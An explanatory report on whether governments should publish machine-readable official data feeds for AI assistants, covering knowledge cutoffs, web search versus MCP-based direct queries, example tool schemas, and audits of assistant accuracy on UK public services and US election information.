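# Official data feeds for AI assistants: should governments publish machine-readable facts for AI systems to retrieve?

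## What is an official data feed, and why would an AI assistant need one?

An official data feed is data that a public body keeps up to date and publishes in a form that software can query or download. Transport departments publish live traffic conditions this way, and statistical offices publish population counts and price indices. For years the main users were developers, who built websites and apps with the data. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions in ordinary language, are newer users. People ask them what a passport costs or how many people live in a town, and an assistant can answer without contacting the public body that holds the fact. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues report in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, a pilot study from the US General Services Administration, that ChatGPT referred 12 million visits to US federal websites in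 August 2025. That count excludes people who read the answer and didn't click through to a site.

### Answering from training

Each assistant is built on a large language model, a program that takes text and computes which words are likely to come next. During training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the program and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. If enough of that text gave the price of a British passport as £94.50, the parameters make "£94.50" a likely continuation of a sentence about the price, but the model has no table of fees in which to look it up. For this reason, the US Department of Commerce, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025), advises developers not to let their systems return statistics straight from training data.

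The training text also ends at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. Developers could keep adding newer text, but Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMLagBench* that retraining a large model is often impractical and that new material can damage what the model learned earlier. Major updates are therefore rare, and when a fact changes after the cutoff, the model keeps the old version until the next release.

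On 18 March 2026 the UK government announced, in *New fees for passport applications* (2026), that the standard adult fee for an online application from within the country would rise from £94.50 to £102 on 8 April. On 9 June Anthropic released a model whose training text ended in January, according to the specifications in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, so that text could not have included the announcement. The next version came out on 1 September with text up to June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which left a shorter gap. Older models also stay in use. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with training data that ends in July 2025.

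The cutoff is also imprecise. Pęzik and colleagues tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which the answers got sharply worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021. It declined about a third of the questions about events after the drop and attempted the rest, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after its own last drop.

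*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two errors that models make on questions about the period after their training cutoff. They may give an answer that used to be true, which is called stale recall, or make one up, which is called confabulation. Of the six small open models tested, Llama 2 had the earliest cutoff and made the most errors of both kinds, partly because more of the questions fell after its training ended. With official facts, stale recall is probably harder to spot than confabulation, because an outdated answer such as £94.50 for a British passport was once correct and appeared on many reliable pages.

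### Web search and direct query

Developers deal with the cutoff through grounding, which means making the assistant base its answer on a source it fetches when the user asks.

The common method is web search. The assistant turns the question into search terms, receives a list of pages, reads some of them and writes an answer from them. This may work well for the passport question, since the GOV.UK page *Passport fees* lists £102 in a plain table. But an unrelated site has a page with the same title, apparently an old copy of the government's, that still lists £72.50. According to the government's notice *Proposed changes to passport application fees*, even the fee that applied until February 2023 was higher, at £75.50.

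Large datasets cause AI assistants more trouble than single fees do. Mendoza and colleagues suspect one reason is JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser and fills in the figures after the page has opened. A program that collects only the page's text may find no figures. They also describe a worse problem with CDC PLACES, a federal dataset of local health statistics. Assistants linked to the dataset's website but gave numbers that they had queried wrongly or that did not come from the dataset. Someone who checked the link would see a government site and have little reason to doubt the number.

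With a direct query, the assistant doesn't read web pages. It sends a structured request to the publisher's own system, specifying, for example, the type of passport and the date, and receives the matching value. Assistants increasingly send these requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. The assistant still has to pick the right dataset and request the right value, but it no longer has to guess which of several web pages is current.

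### What a record contains

A feed that answered the passport question might hold a record like the one below. The fee, date and regulations are real, but the layout and version numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Item | Standard adult passport, online application from within the UK |
| Amount | £102.00 |
| Publisher | Home Office |
| In force from | 8 April 2026 |
| Legal source | Immigration, Nationality and Passports (Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026 |
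| Version | 2 (replaces version 1, £94.50) |

The record is *machine-readable* if software can process it without a person's help and without losing its meaning, which is roughly the US legal definition in *44 U.S.C. § 3502* (2018). A scanned fee notice does not qualify. An *API*, or application programming interface, is a documented way for one program to request data from another. Here a request would name the item and a date, and the reply would be the record.

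Everything in the table apart from the amount is *metadata*, data that describe other data. Without it, a reader couldn't tell what 102 refers to. Under the same US statute, metadata can include source, rights, accuracy, frequency, publisher and *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way. The provenance of this fee starts with the regulations, dated 17 March 2026 in UK Parliament's record of the instrument, and runs through the Home Office to the published figure.

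A *version* is the data as published at one moment, kept so that people can retrieve it later. Anyone disputing a charge from March 2026 needs version 1. The Home Office already publishes a dated list of fees, *UK passport fees transparency data* (2026). The edition dated 30 June appeared on 8 July. These editions serve as versions as long as the old ones remain available.

The Department of Commerce wants data for AI systems to be "machine-understandable" as well as machine-readable. The glossary in its guidelines contrasts the column labels "TP_POP_01" and "Total Population". Software can process either label, but the first means nothing without the key to the coding system.

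### Facts that a government sets, measures or judges

Official statements differ in what makes them true, and so in how much weight the word "official" can bear.

Governments set some facts themselves. The passport fee is £102 because regulations set it at £102, and a tax return is due on a certain day because the law specifies that day. No outside expert could discover that the true fee is different. The only possible mistakes are clerical, such as a web page miscopying the regulations, in which case the regulations apply. For facts like these, the official source is authoritative in the strongest sense, within the place and period that the rule covers.

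Population and gross domestic product (GDP) are different, because the government measures them. The Department of Commerce's standard example is Suitland, a community in Maryland. The number of people who live there doesn't depend on what the Census Bureau publishes, just as the output of the US economy doesn't depend on what the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates. These agencies are authoritative because of their methods, their scale and their access to records that nobody else has. They can still be wrong, and they revise their own figures, so a good answer includes a date and, where there is one, a margin of error. The department's glossary describes authoritative data as coming from a recognised or official source whose mission is to publish reliable data. That describes the publisher's role and doesn't guarantee that a given number is right.

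Another kind of official information is judgement, such as a foreign ministry's advice on whether a country is safe to visit, or a health agency's view of how much lead in a worker's blood calls for action. The source is authoritative in that it has a mandate to advise and should have consulted people who know the evidence, but another competent body may reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

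Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in manufacturing workers required intervention. The model relied on higher US workplace thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024. The researchers present this as a case of outdated knowledge, which it is for a European employer. But the US and the EU also set different limits, so an up-to-date US feed would not have helped a factory in Lyon. The example also involves two kinds of official information, since the limit is something a government sets, while the view that workers' health requires it is a judgement.

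### From public body to user

Information from a public body passes through several steps, usually run by different people, before it reaches the person asking, and the answer can go wrong at any of them.

| Link | What should happen | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | The Home Office decides and records the new fee | The record is wrong, late or missing |
| Published data | It releases the fee with date, publisher and version | The number appears without its context, or only in a PDF |
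| Catalogue | An index of datasets lists the fee data | Nobody can find the dataset, or the link is dead |
| Connection | An API or MCP server passes on the request and the reply | The service is down, or returns the wrong field |
| Assistant | It queries the feed and reports the result | It answers from training instead, or misreads the reply |
| User | The person reads the answer and acts on it | The question left out something that matters, such as the applicant's age |

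Problems with data catalogues are easy to underestimate. In March 2026 the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested the UK government's plan for a National Data Library by bringing together more than 100,000 public datasets on one experimental platform. Horton (2026) reported in *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI* that the test raised serious concerns about whether the data were ready for AI use.

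Publishing and cataloguing data does not mean that a model will learn it in training, either. The institute tested this earlier, in *Methods to assess the UK government's current role as a data provider* (2024), by prompting language models for figures from data.gov.uk, the national catalogue. The attempts largely failed, and a summary in the Open Source Initiative's *Governments as data providers for AI* adds that the models could not reliably recall even figures that newspapers had reprinted. If models do not learn such figures in training, someone has to build a connection between the assistant and the data.

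### The case for feeds and the main doubts

USAFacts, a nonpartisan American group that makes government figures accessible to the public, argues in *AI-Ready Data* that because training is so expensive, a model can end up as a snapshot of the world on the day it was trained. Web search brings in fresher material but may also bring in outdated sites and irrelevant results. The group therefore favours combining a model with retrieval and testing the combination for accuracy. It asks agencies for APIs with few limits on use, structured files instead of PDFs, version tracking, and test questions that developers can run against their own products. It also says developers should cite the official API, not a stored copy.

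The Department of Commerce publishes more than 150,000 datasets. It says it wants a person who asks for the population of Suitland to get an accurate and properly sourced figure, and AI systems to give its data priority over "non-authoritative and potentially inaccurate sources". An assistant that takes the correct number from a second-hand site meets the first aim only in part, because the figure is accurate but not properly sourced, and it does not meet the second. If an assistant cannot reach outside data, the department wants it to send the user to the official website or write an API query for the user to run.

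The Open Data Institute thinks general-purpose models are not good enough to inform citizens accurately. It wants better data, along with assistants that are tailored to public questions and audited for accuracy and balance. *An actionable framework for AI-ready data* (Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) explains how the institute thinks data should be prepared. The UK government based its own guidance, *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026), on that framework, which covers technical format, data quality, legal compliance and responsible management.

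A government can publish a feed but cannot make an assistant use it, and the Department of Commerce concedes that there is no guaranteed way to put official data first without developers' cooperation. Some data owners also object that they never designed their data for language models, and Mendoza and colleagues expect them to argue that investing in access would only encourage misuse. The reply is that the data are already in training text and people already ask about them, so holding back protects nobody. This is persuasive about demand, but it does not show that a feed prevents misreading. Britain's National Audit Office, cited in the UK guidelines, warns that raw data or a basic API without information on quality and provenance can itself lead to misunderstanding. A feed may not be worth building for a fact like the passport fee, which any competent search should find on a single GOV.UK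 page. The need looks greater for statistics buried in large databases. A feed also passes on whatever the government puts into it, including errors, contested judgements and figures altered for political reasons.

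## How often do AI assistants get official facts wrong?

The value of a feed depends partly on how often assistants get facts wrong without one. Error rates in audits from 2025 and 2026 range from zero to more than one answer in three, largely because the testers asked different questions and counted different things as wrong. Developers also replace their models every few months, so each rate applies only to the versions tested.

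### Benefits, taxes and other UK services

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on questions about UK government services, including benefits, taxes and immigration. The researchers had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions and answers from the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages, producing a dataset of 22,066 pairs called CitizenQuery-UK. To make the questions sound natural, they based the style on posts from public forums, mainly Reddit, and assigned the questions to imaginary people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. Seven models answered 7,355 of the questions, and the four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500.

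None of the models could search the web, so the results, published in February 2026, show what the models recalled from training. They are relevant when an assistant answers without looking anything up, but they don't show how well ChatGPT or Gemini performs with search switched on.

An answer about benefits can be partly right, so the researchers scored individual claims, using an adapted version of FActScore, an earlier method for checking long texts. A small classifier first removes refusals, which here include answers that only dispute the question or present two sides of it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, then splits each remaining answer into separate claims. "You must be over 18 and live in the UK", for example, contains two. The same model compares every claim with the reference answer and marks it as supported if the reference backs it up. The score combines two ratios:

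- precision = S / M
- recall = S / K, with a maximum of 1
- score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

S is the number of supported claims, M the number of claims in the model's answer, and K the number of facts in the reference. Precision falls when a model adds claims the reference does not support, and recall falls when the model leaves facts out. If the reference has 10 facts and supports 9 of the model's 12 claims, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and the score is about 0.82. The highest possible score is 1.

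The table gives results for models that saw no example answers beforehand. The last column is the average number of claims a model made beyond the number of facts in the reference.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Refusals | Extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
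| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

Every model's typical answer scored well, but a minority of very bad answers pulled the means below the medians. ChatGPT 5.2's mean, median and spread are consistent with about one answer in seven scoring near zero and the rest around 0.95. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower median but less variation. The researchers see this unevenness as a barrier to trust because the failures are hard to predict.

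The models almost never refused. The classifier used to detect refusals mistook about one valid answer in 150 for a refusal, and most of the refusal rates are no higher than that. When the researchers showed the models three example answers first, six models wrote less, and five of those six scored lower, apparently because the shorter answers left out correct information as well as padding.

Models that answer more questions correctly don't seem to be reliably better at acknowledging their limits. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) found this in *From Values to Benchmarks*, which tested more than 30 models in Dutch for the City of Amsterdam. The knowledge questions came from general benchmarks, so the finding is about model behaviour in general, not official facts in particular. The city's experts told the researchers they could accept a model that failed to answer, as long as it was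 honest about it.

CitizenQuery counts a true claim against a model if the reference omits it, so a score of 0.81 does not mean that 19% of what the model wrote was false. This makes models look worse than they are, but the judge may also have made some scores too high. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.87 despite making almost 17 more claims per answer than the reference had facts. With a ten-fact reference, that would require about 21 supported claims out of 27, and ten facts can hardly support 21 different claims. Either the answers were very repetitive or the judge accepted claims that were not in the reference. In a check of 100 outputs, the researchers found that the judge mostly agreed with human reviewers and that few claims overlapped, so the high score remains unexplained.

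Llama 3.1 8B judged the answers and was also one of the models tested. It ranked above all four ChatGPT models, and Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers.

The synthetic questions have limits too. Each one comes from a page that answers it, whereas a real person may need facts from several pages or ask about something that no page covers. The scoring assumes that every reference answer represents its page perfectly, but three people reviewed a sample of only 100 question-answer pairs. GOV.UK also changes, so as the benchmark ages, a model could lose marks for correctly stating a newer rule. The scores are probably good enough to compare models roughly, but not to estimate how often a member of the public gets a wrong answer.

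An older experiment by the Open Data Institute suggests where models get the information they recall. *Methods to assess the UK government's current role as a data provider* describes how researchers made models, including Llama 3.1 8B, forget 20 government web pages on welfare, more than half of them about Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. The technique, called unlearning, adjusts a model's parameters so that it gets worse at predicting the chosen text, while its predictions of other text stay roughly the same.

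The researchers asked the models 18 questions before and after, and looked for errors such as wrong amounts or missing conditions. They concluded that government websites were an important source for the models, but more so on some subjects than others. Where the websites mattered less, the models had presumably learned the same facts from other sites. The test was small and the models date from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

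### Election information

Researchers have tested AI assistants extensively on election information, particularly before the US midterms of 3 November 2026. Most recent audits used assistants that could search the web, so their results are closer to what people see.

The lowest error rates come from *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the American group States United. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI summaries contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the group found no errors in 402 responses. However, the first round covered how to register and when elections would take place in six states, while the second covered a wider range of questions in three.

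Partway through the second round, Google began answering election questions with only lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses took this form, so they made no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Omissions were worst in Arizona, where candidates were still filing at the time.

In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, carried out a stricter audit. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. The researchers first compiled a full answer to each question from official sources, including deadlines and exceptions. Of the 900 English responses, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% got the main point right but were unclear or left out something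 a voter might need, 6% were out of date and 6% were wrong in some other way.

GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete English answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. The other four models scored much lower, with Grok 4.3 at 66%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 63% and Meta's Muse Spark at 61%. In Spanish, the overall figure fell to 55%.

The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so the questions were harder than those most voters would ask. They also asked each question only once and tested five of the models through APIs, which may behave differently from the consumer apps.

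In the autumn the Washington Post set an even harder task, described in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026). The newspaper asked six assistants to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. In 48% of them, the assistant did not say which congressional district the address was in. When it did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. About 11% of all the guides therefore gave the wrong district, and about 41% gave the right one. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong less often, but only because they usually named no district.

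The 48% is easy to misread as an error rate. The subheading of *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) makes this mistake, although the article itself describes the figure correctly. It is also unclear how many voters such errors reach. Wilkins cites an October Pew survey in which 8% of US voters had used a chatbot for election information, while Schaul and Duncan cite another survey in which two in five Americans had.

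OpenAI and Anthropic have announced partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation that supplies voting information. The Post still found serious errors in their assistants' guides, though it is unclear whether the guides used Democracy Works' information.

Two further audits are harder to compare with these. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports on 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms about 63 contested races. Accuracy differed substantially between platforms and between English and Spanish. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a higher error rate from a Forum AI study, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained a factual error. But Forum AI's questions covered the news,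 including politics and foreign affairs, and a feed of voting rules would answer few of them.

Much of the disagreement among the tests of voting information probably comes from how specific their questions were. Many websites repeat election dates and registration steps, and States United found no errors on basic questions like these in its later round. The June audit covered conditional rules, some of them new, and 12% of the English answers were out of date or wrong. The Post's question depended on a single address.

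Tests in 2024 found serious problems in models that developers have since replaced. In *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) had experts examine five leading models and found that the answers were often inaccurate or misleading. PBS reported that four of the five gave wrong answers about Nevada, indicating that voters could not register in the last weeks before an election, although the state had allowed election-day registration since 2019. In Germany, AlgorithmWatch collected 598,717 responses about three state elections and found inaccurate answers, including made-up scandals. It shared its findings with the companies partway through the study, and only Microsoft's outputs changed.

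### Why the answers were wrong

For anyone deciding whether to build a feed, the causes of errors matter more than the total number. Outside testers have to partly guess at the causes, because they see only the assistant's answer and its links.

Out-of-date answers are the most obvious errors for an official data feed to target. In 2026, Arizona voters have five calendar days after an election to confirm a signature that officials could not match, but five of the six models in the June audit gave the older limit of five business days. The models did similarly badly on Arizona as a whole, so De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find. A feed that gave each rule a start and end date could remove this kind of error.

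All six models answered, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania officials could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had misdated the envelope or left the date off. A 2025 court ruling had ended that practice. A feed that carried only the text of the election law might contain the same error, since a ruling can change what a law does without changing its wording. Someone at the election office would have to read the ruling and update the record.

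Some mistakes came from second-hand sources. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited a website that placed the county in the wrong congressional district. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner, who described himself to the Post as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had used it. An official feed would help here if the assistant used it ahead of the open web.

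The June audit found no clear link between the types of source a model cited and the accuracy of its answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but 95% of GPT-5.5's citations went to government sites, compared with 38% of Gemini's.

AI assistants often answer election questions for the wrong jurisdiction because the rules and races depend on where the voter lives. Google's AI Mode placed an address from Maryland's 4th district in the 5th, then listed a congressman as a candidate even though he had announced his retirement in January. A feed that matched addresses to districts could correct the first mistake, and an up-to-date candidate list could correct the second. But the assistant would still need the address. When States United asked for the nearest polling place without giving an address, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of its answers, compared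 with 33.6% for other questions. Referring the user to the official lookup tool was the right response, and it would still be right with a feed unless the assistant asked for the address.

Invented details are harder to trace. ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri address included a US Senate race that did not exist, and Muse Spark twice wrongly gave the date of the midterms as 4 November. In 2024, Llama 2 told users that Californians could vote by text message, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. A feed of races, dates and voting methods would contain the correct information, but an assistant that never consults it can still make something up. The models in the June audit could search the web, but some of their answers cited no sources, and only a third of those answers were complete.

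The most common problem in that audit was that answers left out a condition. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four digits from an identification number on the ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. The models could evidently find the exception but often left it out when the question was broader.

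The models cited a similar mix of sources in English and Spanish, but their Spanish answers were less accurate, and about 64% of that drop came from incomplete or unclear answers. A feed can store each exception next to its rule, which should make omissions less likely, but the assistant may still leave out part of the record. In the English answers, more than half of the flaws were omissions or unclear wording, and about a fifth were out-of-date information, so a feed that only kept facts current would have fixed a minority of them.

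## How does an assistant get a fact from a government feed?

During an online seminar in January 2026, Bella Mendoza, a data scientist at the US Department of Commerce, asked Claude Sonnet 4 what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, had short sleep in 2018. The answer is in PLACES, the local health dataset of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data* reports that Claude searched the web, tried and failed to reach the dataset directly, and gave Mendoza instructions for finding the figure by hand. When she asked again with an MCP server for PLACES connected, Claude answered immediately and added a confidence interval and the county's population.

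A single demonstration helps show how the connection works but proves little about accuracy. The pilot study by Mendoza and colleagues measured accuracy over many questions.

### From the question to the number

Three pieces of software exchange messages. The model interprets the user's question. The *client*, which is part of the assistant's app, carries messages between the model and outside services. The *MCP server* translates the model's requests into queries for the dataset's API. Luke Keller, the US Census Bureau's chief innovation officer, compared MCP to a "switchboard operator" at the same seminar.

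The client starts by requesting a list of the server's tools. A tool is a function that does one job, such as looking up an estimate. Under the protocol's current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), the reply gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and an *input schema*, which lists the values the tool needs and the form they must take. An invented tool for the Worcester question might look like this:

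```json
{
  "name": "get_places_estimate",
  "description": "Returns one CDC PLACES health estimate for adults
                  in one US area. Use the survey year, not the
                  release year.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "year":      { "type": "integer" },
      "measure":   { "enum": ["SLEEP", "CASTHMA", "ACCESS2"] },
      "area_type": { "enum": ["county", "place", "tract", "zip"] },
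      "area":      { "type": "string",
                     "description": "Name and state" }
    },
    "required": ["year", "measure", "area_type", "area"]
  }
}
```

The model reads the tool's description as text, just as it reads the question, and decides whether the tool fits. It then fills in the values: 2018, SLEEP, county, and "Worcester County, MA".

The schema prevents some mistakes. "Short sleep" is not a permitted measure, so the model has to pick the matching code from a list. Some codes would be hard to guess, such as ACCESS2, which means having no health insurance, according to the tool description of Glama's *cdc_places_health*, an unofficial PLACES server. The area type matters because Worcester is both a city and a county, and PLACES covers counties, towns and cities, census tracts and ZIP code areas, according to CDC's *About PLACES*. The state matters because Maryland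 also has a Worcester County.

The client sends the completed request to the server, which builds the API query. PLACES sits on Socrata, a data platform that many US agencies use, and the query amounts to a request for the row whose year, measure and county match. The API returns the row, and the server passes it back in a response such as this one, in which the percentages and the population are invented:

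```json
{
  "area": "Worcester County, MA",
  "measure": "Sleeping less than 7 hours, adults",
  "survey_year": 2018,
  "crude_percent": 35.0,
  "crude_95_percent_interval": [34.0, 36.0],
  "age_adjusted_percent": 35.5,
  "population": 800000,
  "source": "CDC PLACES, 2020 release"
}
```

The model writes its answer from this data and must choose which percentage to report. The crude percentage describes the adults who actually live in the county. The age-adjusted percentage is what one would expect if the county had a standard mix of ages, so it is better for comparing counties. The crude figure answers the Worcester question. For Kauai County, Hawaii, the real 2018 figures for short sleep were 36.9% crude and 38.1% age-adjusted, according to the answer key that Mendoza and colleagues used. Both figures are estimates, which CDC produces by fitting a statistical model to survey answers, and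 a careful reply would mention that.

### What the builder of the server has to know

The year is the easiest value to get wrong. CDC names each PLACES release after the year it comes out, but most of the survey data are two years older. The 2020 release used the 2018 survey for 23 measures and the 2017 survey for four others on blood pressure and cholesterol (CDC, 2020). Someone who wants 2018 sleep data therefore needs the 2020 release. When ChatGPT and Gemini gave wrong PLACES figures in the pilot, Mendoza and colleagues traced most of the errors to confusion between the release year and the survey year. The documentation that explained the gap was on a third-party site and mentioned only one release. CDC's own methodology page and FAQ didn't mention the gap.

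The builder of a server can deal with this once for every user, by adding a line to the description or having the server select the right release. But the builder has to know the data well. A server that subtracted two years from the release year would get the year wrong for sleep, because the survey asks about sleep only every other year. The 2023 release has 2021 figures for most measures but 2020 figures for sleep, according to the catalogue entry for CDC's *PLACES Place Data (GIS Friendly Format), 2023 release* (2023), so the server would present the 2020 sleep figures as figures for 2021.

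Mendoza and colleagues conclude that the people who manage a dataset should help design its server from the start. They are uneasy about existing unofficial servers for federal data, whose makers may not know such details.

PLACES was the simpler of the pilot's two datasets. The other, USAspending, records federal contracts, grants and loans. Its API has more than a hundred endpoints, each returning a different kind of data. The team built tools for twelve of them and later decided it should have combined related requests into fewer tools, as the USAspending website does. A long list of tools takes more work to maintain and makes it harder for the model to choose the right one.

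Large replies also cause problems. Claude Desktop seemed to limit each result to about one megabyte at the time, and a long table can overwhelm a model. The team advises sending a summary first and the details on request. It also saw models use an unsuitable tool when the right one didn't exist, and give a wrong answer when they might otherwise have reported that they couldn't find the figure.

MCP appeals to publishers mainly because one server works with many assistants. The World Bank's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) for AI-centric Data Dissemination* describes how each assistant used to need its own connector for each data source. With 4 assistants and 50 sources, that meant 200 connectors. With a common protocol, each assistant needs one client and each source needs one server, for a total of 54 programs. To look up Nigeria's GDP growth in 2020, any compatible assistant can call the same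 tool with the indicator code, the country code and the year.

The World Bank also argues that once a catalogue has an MCP server, any compatible assistant can query it without further integration work. No further programming is needed, but somebody still has to connect the server to the assistant. In the pilot, the server ran on the tester's own computer, and Mendoza and colleagues say that set-up involves finding the server, perhaps downloading its code, and changing the assistant's settings. They consider this impractical for the general public and recommend that agencies host their servers online.

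A July 2026 revision of the protocol should make hosting simpler. Model Context Protocol lists the changes, which include removing the opening exchange between client and server and the sessions that followed it. Each request now carries its own details, so an agency with heavy traffic can let any of its machines answer any request.

### India's four steps

India's Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation (MoSPI) hosts its server at a web address that users can add to Claude, ChatGPT or another compatible assistant. MoSPI's *eSankhyiki MCP Server* sets out four tools in a fixed order:

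1. `list_datasets` shows which datasets exist.
2. `get_indicators` shows what a chosen dataset measures.
3. `get_metadata` returns the available filters.
4. `get_data` fetches the figures.

Suppose someone asks about unemployment among young women in Kerala. The assistant would find a labour survey in the first step, the unemployment rate indicator in the second, and the exact options for state, sex, age group and year in the third. It would see every value it needs to enter before requesting any data, so it would have no reason to guess that the code for Kerala is "KL" or that the youngest age group is 18 to 24.

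This order also lets the assistant see which data are missing before it requests any. If a server for PLACES worked this way, the filter options for sleep would include 2018 and 2020 but not 2021, and an assistant could tell the user that no 2021 figure exists.

The pilot's tool for looking up a single PLACES estimate needs the right year, measure and area all at once. This is manageable because PLACES has only a few dozen measures, which fit into one description. A statistics ministry has far too many indicators for that. The World Bank's example server takes an intermediate approach, with one tool that searches for indicators by meaning and another that retrieves the chosen one. India's design requires extra requests, each of which takes time, and choosing the wrong dataset in the first step can still lead to a valid query for the wrong figure.

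### Other ways to reach the same figure

Assistants can reach official data without MCP, and most publishers already support at least one of the other routes.

| Route | What the publisher has to provide | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | Pages that search engines can index, with the figures in the page text | JavaScript loads the figures later, or the search finds an old or second-hand page |
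| Bulk download | Complete files at stable addresses, with a key to the columns | The file is too large to read, or the assistant works from an old copy |
| Page markup | Labels in the page's code for such things as title, publisher and date | The labels usually describe the dataset without giving its values |
| Code written from the API documentation | An open API with complete documentation | The documentation leaves out a detail, and the query fails or returns the wrong row |
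| MCP server | An API, a server that runs reliably and clear tool descriptions | The user has not connected it, no tool fits, or the API is down |

**Web pages.** The interactive websites for both datasets in the pilot load their figures with JavaScript, so software that collects only the page's text misses them. Publishers can avoid this by assembling the full page on their servers before sending it, but Mendoza and colleagues warn that rebuilding an old site this way is often slow and expensive.

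Some assistants can operate a browser and click through a site as a person would. In the pilot, an assistant tried this on USAspending. It loaded the pages but did not apply the right filters, and after more than 16 minutes it gave a wrong answer. With the MCP server, an assistant got the right answer in about a minute. Browser agents have improved since that test in 2025, but they still have to figure out how each site's menus and filters work.

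Even when figures are in plain text, the search may lead to the wrong page. *Why AI is picking up incorrect government information* (spitevillage, 2026) quotes a government blog post that describes an AI search about registering a company. The main GOV.UK page was up to date, but the search included the word "charity", and the AI took its information from a neglected page that mentioned charities. Hardly anyone would have found that page before AI search, since people rarely search so narrowly or read so far down the results.

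For the Worcester question, a search might turn up NBC Boston's *Are You Getting Enough Sleep?*, which gives the county's figure as 38% and attributes it to the latest PLACES data. An assistant could easily offer that number as the answer for 2018.

Bulk download, which gives the assistant a complete file, works better for questions that involve many rows. One question in the pilot was about the average cancer rate across all census tracts in Davidson, North Carolina. A tool that returns one estimate at a time would need a separate request for each tract, so the team built extra tools for regional comparisons. An assistant that can run code could calculate the average from the file.

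The UK government recommends bulk downloads as well as APIs in *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI*. It praises the tax authority, HMRC, for publishing council tax data in detailed and summary form. HMRC offers the data as CSV, a plain-text table that almost any program can open, and as Parquet, a compact format for large datasets. But a downloaded file doesn't update, so an assistant may use it long after the publisher has corrected the original.

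**Page markup.** Schema.org is a shared vocabulary of labels that publishers add to a page's code. Readers don't see the labels, but a search engine can use them to recognise that a page describes a dataset and to identify its title, publisher and dates. *Open data infrastructure in the age of generative AI* (Simperl, 2026) reports that Google Dataset Search, which relies on such labels, had indexed 45 million datasets. Markup would help an assistant find PLACES, but the assistant would have to get the Worcester figure another way. For a single fact such as a passport fee, the markup could contain the amount itself.

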